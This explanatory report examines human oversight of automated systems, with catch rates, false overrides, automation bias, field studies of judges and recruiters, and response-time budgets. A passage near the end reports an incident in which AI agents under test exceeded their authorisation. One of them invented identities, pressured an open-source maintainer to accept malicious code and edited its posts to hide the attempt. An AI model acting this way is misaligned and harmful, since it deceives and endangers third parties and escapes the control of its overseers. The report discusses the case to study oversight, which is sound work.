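# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated systems: what human intervention adds and where it fails

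## What a human check on an automated system consists of

A human check is any arrangement in which a person can approve, stop, change or reverse what an automated system does. A radiologist who can correct an AI's reading of a scan provides one, and so does the safety driver in a self-driving test car. Researchers mostly call this "human oversight", as does the European Union's AI Act, which requires it for high-risk systems. Organisations rely on these checks because automated systems make mistakes and a person seems an obvious way to catch them, but how many the person catches depends on how the work is set up.

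For example, a bank customer sends £14,000 to her builder, whom she has never paid before. The payment looks like fraud, so the bank's fraud software holds it and proposes to freeze her account. The freeze takes effect only if an employee approves it, and the payment stays on hold until he responds.

The employee has to do four things to prevent the freeze. He has to notice that this proposal differs from the other two hundred in his queue. He has to understand it, which in this case requires finding the message where the customer told the bank about the building work. He has to decide to reject the proposal, although the software rates the payment as high-risk and nobody will blame him for agreeing. And he has to act before harm is done, because if the case stays open over the weekend, the builder still goes unpaid.

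*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computing, psychology and law, describes nearly the same sequence in four steps: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist uses software that looks for bleeding in head scans. She detects a false finding, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the software and changes the report.

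Failure at any one step defeats the check. Suppose that the bank employee gets each step right nine times in ten, given that the earlier steps went well. All four steps then go right in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so he lets through about a third of the wrongful freezes even though he does every part of his job fairly well. If his manager dislikes rejections and he therefore decides correctly only three times in ten, the check works in 22% of cases. A better screen that raised his rate of noticing from 90% to 99% would increase that to only 24%.

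Real checks have broken at each of these points. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for data protection in the EU's own institutions, collected a number of cases, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes these:

- Noticing: in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.
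- Understanding: software on Boeing's 737 MAX sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little training and information about it hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.
- Deciding: between 2014 and 2019 Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category on paper, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.
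- Acting: in 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

This sorting is slightly too simple. The Polish advisers also had too many clients and too little training, so they would have had trouble noticing and understanding errors even under a more relaxed manager.

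### Before, during and after the act

A person can check an automated action before it happens, while it is happening or afterwards. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for approval, as the bank's software does. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts while someone watches and can step in. Review afterwards often starts because somebody complained. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar, draws these distinctions in her contribution to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

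Approval beforehand can prevent all the harm of a wrong action if the reviewer recognises that the action is wrong. It cannot prevent harm caused by the delay, or catch actions that the system should have proposed but didn't. If a real theft looks ordinary to the bank's software, the money leaves and no request reaches the employee. Designers easily miss this gap because a person has approved every action on record.

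Supervision during the act suits systems that cannot wait for approval. The bank could let its software freeze accounts at once while an employee watches the list of freezes and lifts the mistaken ones. The customer might then lose access to her account for ten minutes instead of a week. Supervision can shorten harm in this way, but it cannot undo what happens before the person steps in, and a car heading towards a pedestrian may hit them before anyone can intervene. The supervisor's task is also harder in one respect, because the person has to spot problems without a request for approval to draw attention to them.

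Review afterwards can reverse only some harm. The bank can unfreeze an account and refund a fee, but it cannot restore a house purchase that fell through. Later review is better than the other two at finding patterns, which helps prevent further harm. An employee who sees one case at a time cannot tell that the software freezes one group of customers twice as often as another, but an auditor with a year of records can. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

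The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That seems right, but the same document gives an example of a check that comes too late to prevent some of the harm. Police software may pick out a person for arrest and search, and an officer may later see the mistake and release him. The officer's assessment comes before any charge but after the arrest. A check made before the final decision can therefore still come after most of the damage, so it matters which harm the check precedes.

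### Catch rates, false overrides and two ways of erring

An override is a reviewer's decision to replace or block the system's output. Overrides can be right or wrong, so judging a reviewer requires two measures. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces or blocks.

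The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track the error detection rate and the override frequency. The error detection rate is close to what this report calls the catch rate. Override frequency is much easier to collect, but it can be badly misleading on its own. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, two reviewers who each override 60 outputs have the same override frequency, even if one catches most of the errors and the other catches few.

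Anna corrects 40 of the 50 errors and spoils 20 of the 950 correct outputs, so her catch rate is 80% and her false override rate is about 2%. Ben corrects 10 errors and spoils 50 correct outputs, for a catch rate of 20% and a false override rate of about 5%. Both override 6% of the outputs. Anna's review reduces the number of wrong results from the machine's 50 to 30, while Ben's raises it to 90.

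A low catch rate often comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' standard definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong output, as when the employee approves the freeze on the customer who was paying her builder. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

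*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment on software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software stayed silent about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software at all. This last comparison matters most for designing a check, because it shows that participants with the software did less of the checking they would otherwise have done themselves. The same software helped a great deal when it was right, so the value of having a person present cannot be judged from cases where the system works well.

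*Alert fatigue* is the opposite tendency, in which people respond less to alerts when there are many and most are false or unimportant. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found no agreed definition in the medical literature, and many publications offered none, but most describe staff who face too many alarms, grow insensitive to them and respond late or switch them off. A trial protocol for intensive-care units, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, notes the danger that people dismiss relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. Dismissing a correct alert counts as a false override. The same nurse can show both tendencies, ignoring a monitor that beeps all day and trusting dosing software that has never been wrong.

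### What the person needs in order to intervene

The four steps describe what has to happen in a single case, but a designer also needs to know what must be in place before any case arrives. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they propose four conditions based on what a person needs in order to do that.

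*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. The bank employee needs to know what the customer's earlier messages said but doesn't need to understand the mathematics of the fraud score.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference. The requirements vary by system. A factory robot might need a stop button, while software that ranks university applicants may only need to let the admissions officer disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a form for submitting objections that the organisation ignores by default. Time pressure can have the same effect if the person has only a split second to override the system.

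*Self-control* means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. This condition depends as much on the job as on willpower. If watching over a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job doesn't meet the condition, no matter whom the company hires. Lack of sleep can also undermine self-control.

*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the people affected. The clearest violation is a racist reviewer of an admissions system who overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. A more ordinary violation comes from management pressure and requires no ill will from the reviewer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to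 override the notices in theory, but performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and no experiment has set a threshold for any of them. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and that they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The list works well for finding out why a check must fail but is much weaker as proof that a check will succeed, since an informed, empowered, alert and well-meaning person can still misread a scan.

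Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight capability, which is whether the person is able to act, from intervention feasibility, which is whether an intervention is available and workable in the situation. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of what is going on. Feasibility includes the effort and cost of intervening, and the risk that the intervention itself does damage.

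A person who supervises driverless cars from a control room may have excellent training and full authority to halt any car, yet halting one in a tunnel may be as dangerous as letting it drive on. More training will not solve this problem, because the company has to give the car a safe way to stop. At the Dagstuhl seminar that Langer and colleagues document, a working group asked, among other questions, whether such a safe state exists and whether anyone can enforce it. In the Polish employment offices, by contrast, the override existed but the advisers lacked permission to use it.

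### Two standards of success

A human check can meet every condition above and still leave results worse than before, so an organisation has to define success. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) offers two standards. One is that the person and machine together do better than the machine alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person alone.

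The invented figures below show how an arrangement can meet either standard and fail the other. Each column covers 1,000 cases, and the person would get 800 of them right without any machine.

| | Accurate machine | Weak machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results, machine alone | 900 | 600 |
| Correct results, person alone | 800 | 800 |
| Machine errors that the person corrects | 40 of 100 | 180 of 400 |
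| Correct outputs that the person spoils | 90 of 900 | 30 of 600 |
| Correct results, person and machine together | 850 | 750 |
| Better than the machine alone? | No | Yes |
| No worse than the person alone? | Yes | No |

With the accurate machine, the person has a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 10%. She corrects 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 90 of the 900 correct outputs, which leaves 900 + 40 − 90 = 850 correct. That is more than she would get right alone, but 50 fewer than the machine would get right without her.

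With the weak machine, she catches a slightly larger share of errors, 45%, and spoils only 5% of the correct outputs. The total is 600 + 180 − 30 = 750, well above the machine's 600 but below the 800 she would have reached alone, because she accepted some of the machine's wrong answers where her own would have been right. Physicians whom Schlicker and colleagues asked to judge heart sounds with an AI's help showed something like both failures. They missed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second once it deteriorated.

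Which standard to apply depends on the alternative. A bank that would otherwise let its software freeze accounts unsupervised should compare the human and software together with the software alone. A hospital considering a diagnostic aid for its doctors should compare doctors using the aid with unaided doctors, because that is the care its patients get now. An organisation that reports only the favourable comparison can make a poor arrangement look sound. The figures also give every case equal weight, although cases are rarely equally important. Missing one haemorrhage may be worse than many needless second looks.

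The person overrides 210 of every 1,000 outputs in the weak machine's column. The EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly as poorly designed, and advises against putting it into production until its makers have dealt with the risks. Under that advice, the organisation should repair or drop the weak machine before spending money on a better reviewer.

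## Deciding whether a person will improve the outcome

Whether a reviewer improves on a machine depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors she corrects and how many of its correct outputs she wrongly changes. An organisation can put rough estimates of these into a short formula before it hires anyone. These estimates are often enough to decide, because almost any competent reviewer can improve the results of a poor machine, but very few can improve those of an excellent one.

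### When overrides reduce errors

Call the machine's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and her false override rate *f*. A share *e* of all outputs is wrong. She corrects a share *c* of those, so *e*(1 − *c*) remain wrong. The remaining outputs, a share 1 − *e*, were correct, and she spoils a share *f* of them. The error rate after her review is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her it would be *e*. She reduces the number of errors only if she removes more than she adds:

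*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 8% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results of her reviewing 1,000 outputs from each of three machines.

| Machine's error rate | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Error rate after review | She helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 64 | 16.4% | 12.5% |
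| 10% | 50 | 72 | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 79 | 8.4% | 0.5% |

The reviewer improves the first machine's results, but makes the second's somewhat worse and the third's much worse. When a machine is accurate, she has few errors to correct and many correct outputs that she could spoil. To improve the third machine's results while catching half of its errors, she could spoil no more than about one correct output in 200, which would be hard.

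This reviewer fixes as many errors as she introduces when the machine is wrong 13.8% of the time, which is *f*/(*c* + *f*). If an update cuts the machine's error rate from 20% to 10%, she will introduce more errors than she fixes, even if *c* and *f* stay the same. In practice they would probably change too. She might trust the better machine more and override it less, or the remaining errors might be the hardest to see. So an organisation should measure *c* and *f* again after a major update.

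Equivalently, the reviewer reduces errors if more than half of her overrides are right, a form of the condition that auditors may find easier to use. With the first machine 100 of her 164 overrides are right, with the second 50 of 122, and with the third 5 of 84. An auditor who only wants to know whether she helps or harms can examine her overrides and ignore the thousands of outputs she accepted. The auditor still needs to find out which overrides were right, and in some fields that is very hard.

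A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one, so she helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer can therefore be better than random at spotting errors and still do harm. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to help. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

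### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let *L* be the loss from a machine error that nobody corrects and *K* the cost of a false override. The reviewer then reduces the total cost if

*c* × *e* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *K*

and if the difference also covers her pay. For the reviewer who ruined the 1% machine, this means that an uncorrected error has to cost about 16 times as much as a false override. Plenty of real errors do.

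Suppose software at a chemical plant repeatedly decides whether a reactor may keep running. Once in 10,000 decisions, it wrongly keeps the reactor running, which causes £10 million of damage. An operator would catch half of these errors but would also stop the reactor needlessly in 1% of the other decisions, at a cost of £20,000 each time. Over 10,000 decisions, he would prevent £5 million of damage on average and cause needless stops costing about £2 million. He is worth having even though he makes 200 needless stops for every accident he prevents. If each needless stop cost £60,000, he would no longer be worth having, because the stops would cost about £6 million.

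This is probably the best general argument for keeping people in charge of very accurate machines, but it depends on how often people catch the serious errors. Organisations seldom know that rate, and it may be lower than the average for all errors.

An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, gives some reason to worry. 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers matched the two sources so that the advice was almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

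When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust the worst advice, they tended to change it less.

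A safety check should catch large errors most reliably, but the experiment in which students guessed maths scores suggests that nobody should assume it will. The students had little at stake and little information, so the result may not carry over to a plant operator who can smell smoke. The option to override the model also made people more willing to use it. An organisation may want that, but it should not record it as a gain in accuracy.

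### What experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply fairly directly to human checks.

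Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small loss by the usual conventions. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain.

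The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One of the pooled studies shows the pattern within a single design. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems of the same accuracy on different tasks:

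| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every hundred hotel reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every hundred birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, which fits these results well.

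Organisations usually buy a machine because it does the job better than their staff. In those cases, a person who reviews every output tends to make results worse.

Some features that designers often rely on, including AI explanations and confidence statements, made no detectable difference on average. The type of task did matter. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose among fixed options, a category that includes approving or rejecting an output. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations gained 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

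These averages have several limitations. Results varied greatly between experiments, mostly for reasons other than sampling error. Researchers chose the tasks, and many participants were crowdworkers or students. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed a gain over people alone, so the average gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the loss of 0.23. Most experiments measured only accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth including people who are less accurate on average if they reduce the number of rare and very serious errors.

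The experiments also predate the AI systems of 2024 and later. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This could mean that human-AI combinations were improving, or only that there were too few studies to detect an effect.

The best evidence on newer systems supports the less optimistic reading. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. AI agents found the studies, judged their eligibility and extracted the results, so the findings call for some caution until people have checked a good sample of that work. Still, the agents' mistakes would be unlikely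 to reproduce the earlier pattern by chance.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where person and machine divided the labour. Vaccaro and colleagues had suspected this, but only three of their experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, and the gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rely on. At the bank in the earlier example, the employee might only check whether the customer's messages explain a payment, rather than judge whether it looks fraudulent. The software would then use his answer in its score.

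### Judges, recruiters and call screeners

Field studies observe professionals whose decisions have consequences. But the machine never acts alone in these studies, so researchers have to work out what would have happened without the person.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. A judge then decides whether the defendant goes free before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

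When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn how that defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers got around this problem by using the court's rota, which matched judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone. They drew the same mix of defendants as stricter judges, so the outcomes of their cases indicate how the people the stricter judges detained would have behaved. The researchers could then compare misconduct among the defendants a judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. The number had to be the same because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled merely for being lenient.

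The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, though this figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Judges may care about something other than the algorithm's target. They might, for example, accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues checked several such possibilities. The results were similar when they counted only violent offences, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The law in that city also limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct. Differing aims would be a much stronger objection for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several.

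Recruiters did not do much better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers were free to hire whom they liked. The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker left after 99 days. The researchers therefore measured success by how long people stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter.

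The researchers then counted how often each of 445 managers made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Where exceptions were that much more common, the firm also lost more than half the benefit of introducing the test.

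Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant had turned the job down. This is less likely in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as hires, and exceptions were still linked to shorter stays in those groups. The researchers also checked whether managers made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed. They compared the people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the manager passed over at the time and hired in a later month. The exceptions did not stay longer, as they should have if the managers had known more. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, though the second estimate is noisy. The managers did not seem to be trading long stays for better work either, since exceptions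 brought no noticeable improvement in the firms that recorded output per hour.

This study compares managers who often override the test with managers who rarely do, and it includes no hiring based on the test alone. Its results therefore support overriding the test less often, at least in jobs like these, but not banning overrides.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in a tool for screening reports of child neglect and abuse. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which of these reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault, discovered later, fed the tool some wrong inputs, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and examined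 what staff had done with the wrong ones.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one and about 30% of the rest. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, calls with the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the staff seem to have recognised real risk that the displayed score had missed.

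Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the calls it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They declined 34% of all marked calls and 43% of those marked by mistake, a modest difference in the right direction.

These findings don't contradict the bail study, although people often cite the two on opposite sides. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, so *c* was higher than *f*. The bail study tested whether *c* was higher by enough to improve the outcome. When the machine is accurate, a reviewer can easily meet the first condition but not the second. The hotline figures can't show whether staff met the second, because even a correct score is only one of the things they should consider, and declining to investigate a high-scoring call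 is not necessarily a mistake.

### What the better reviewers had

The hotline staff had information the tool lacked. They heard the call and could directly open the county's records, which were still correct where the tool had misread them. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result. They add that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and wonder whether later hires will develop the same skill.

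Extra information is also the most likely reason a few judges beat the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the others did and for defendants with similar scores, so neither difference explains their better results. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing one in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

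Both groups of judges generally decided from the same kind of written report, before the hearing began. Having additional information was therefore not enough, since most judges used it badly. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, and they had little success in predicting who would do well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, so an organisation would have struggled to pick the better 10% from their CVs.

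It seems sensible for a designer to begin by listing the information the reviewer will have and the machine won't. For the bank employee, this is the customer's message about her builder. If the list is empty, the reviewer can only reconsider the same facts, and she will usually do that worse than an accurate machine. If the list has one or two items, the organisation should also ask whether it could add them to the machine's inputs. That may be cheaper than a reviewer and would help in every case, but it won't work for information nobody can anticipate, such as an unusual remark in a phone call.

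Feedback on past decisions also seems to matter. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so those who wrongly trusted their instincts had little chance to find out. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms give recruiters more feedback on how their hires turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and records which of them told participants how their decisions had turned out. Human–AI combinations looked more promising where participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI. Explanations had made no difference on average in the original analysis, so perhaps people can learn from an explanation only if they later discover whether it was right.

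The evidence for feedback is weaker than the evidence for extra information. The re-analysis compares experiments that also differed in many other ways, and none of the field studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The re-analysis calls for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

Feedback is also hard to arrange, because many overrides make it impossible to find out whether they were right. A judge who releases a defendant against the system's advice will hear about it if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who detains one against advice never learns that the defendant would have turned up in court. Judges therefore see only their mistaken releases, and may well become too strict. An organisation can partly correct this by letting a random sample of harmless-looking cases go ahead and following up on them, but only where a mistake would do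 little damage.

Public scrutiny can make decision-makers more cautious without making them more accurate, so it does not replace feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their old habits shortly afterwards.

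### Two famous rescues and what they cannot tell

People who defend human checks often cite cases in which one person prevented a disaster. The best known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

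Like the better reviewers above, Petrov had information that the automated system lacked, because he knew how a nuclear war would probably begin. But he had no power to launch a strike himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is not certain that war would have followed if he had reported it as genuine.

A more recent case involves AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

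In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, which anyone can inspect and propose changes to. Maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to accept. The agent researched them, invented several online identities and used these to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

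AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI also lacked another possible human check, monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before a general security alert exposed it. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that this lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents of this kind.

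Both stories show that a person can stop something an automated system would have let through, but not how often people do so. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number of errors that got through, which a collection of rescues leaves out. If agents sent malicious code to 100 projects and 95 maintainers accepted it, journalists could still write a true and inspiring article about one of the other five. Some of the 95 might not find out for years that they had accepted malicious code.

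A single case is weak evidence of how often a reviewer catches errors, even if the case is chosen at random. A reviewer who catches only one error in 20 has a 5% chance of catching the one examined, so one success cannot confidently rule out a catch rate that low. If the case was chosen because it was a success, it rules out only a catch rate of zero. Likewise, one disaster, such as the Uber crash in which the safety driver was watching television, does not establish that safety drivers usually fail.

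Rescue stories also leave out the times a person wrongly overrode the machine. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right each time so far, but would also dismiss a real one. A maintainer who rejected every stranger's contribution would have stopped the agent, but would also have lost most of the useful work that strangers offer. To tell a discerning reviewer from one who always refuses, an organisation has to include cases in which the machine was right. It also has to choose the cases before it knows how the reviewer will do, for instance by planting known errors among real work.

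## Working out whether there is time to intervene

A reviewer who recognises every error still cannot prevent harm if she responds too late. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention can prevent harm. That moment comes before the harm itself because systems take time to respond. A car, for instance, keeps moving for some distance after the driver brakes.

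Suppose a pump is overfilling a tank of solvent, and an alarm sounds six minutes before the tank overflows. The operator is busy with another alarm and takes one minute to notice this one. He spends two minutes checking that the sensor isn't faulty, half a minute deciding to stop the flow, and a minute and a half walking to the valve. The valve takes another minute and a half to close, which leaves him a time budget of four and a half minutes. His response takes five, so the solvent spills even though he did nothing unreasonable.

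Timing each part shows what to fix. Training might halve the time he needs to decide, but that would save only 15 seconds, and he would still be late. A valve he could close from the control room would save a minute and a half.

### Why the average response is the wrong figure

Response times can't be less than zero, but a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, often describes them reasonably well. In this distribution, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

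Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all drivers respond to an alert within 3 seconds and 95% within 8 seconds. The average response time is then about 3.6 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds (the median) | 50% |
| 3.6 seconds (the average) | 38% |
| 5 seconds | 20% |
| 8 seconds | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 1% |
| 19 seconds | 0.1% |

If the median driver needs three seconds to respond, about one driver in five would be too late when given five. To reduce that to one in a hundred, the designer has to allow 12 seconds, four times the median. If the five seconds run until the collision and braking takes one of them, drivers have four seconds to respond, and 31% are too late.

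The same calculation works for any median *m*, 95th percentile *p* and time budget *B*. The spread is *s* = ln(*p*/*m*)/1.645, which is about 0.6 here. The share who respond too late is 1 − Φ(ln(*B*/*m*)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a standard spreadsheet function.

Late responses reduce the catch rate. If drivers would handle 90% of hazards correctly given enough time, but respond too late to 20% of them, they catch 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The rate is probably lower in practice, because the hazards that confuse people also slow them down.

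### Drivers and pilots with a few seconds

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

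The longest response time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. People generally took longer when they had more time. Within the same study, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with a large time budget than with a small one. A measured response time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and designers can't assume it will hold under a different time budget.

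Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within studies:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the takeover, rather than alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower* |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower* |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
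| Alert with sound rather than only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster* |
| Second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster* |

The effects with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies. Vibration helped about as much as sound. Age had no consistent effect.

A single rehearsal makes people faster at taking over, so such experiments can underestimate how long car owners need. A participant who takes over several times in an afternoon will look faster than an owner who last had to take over months ago.

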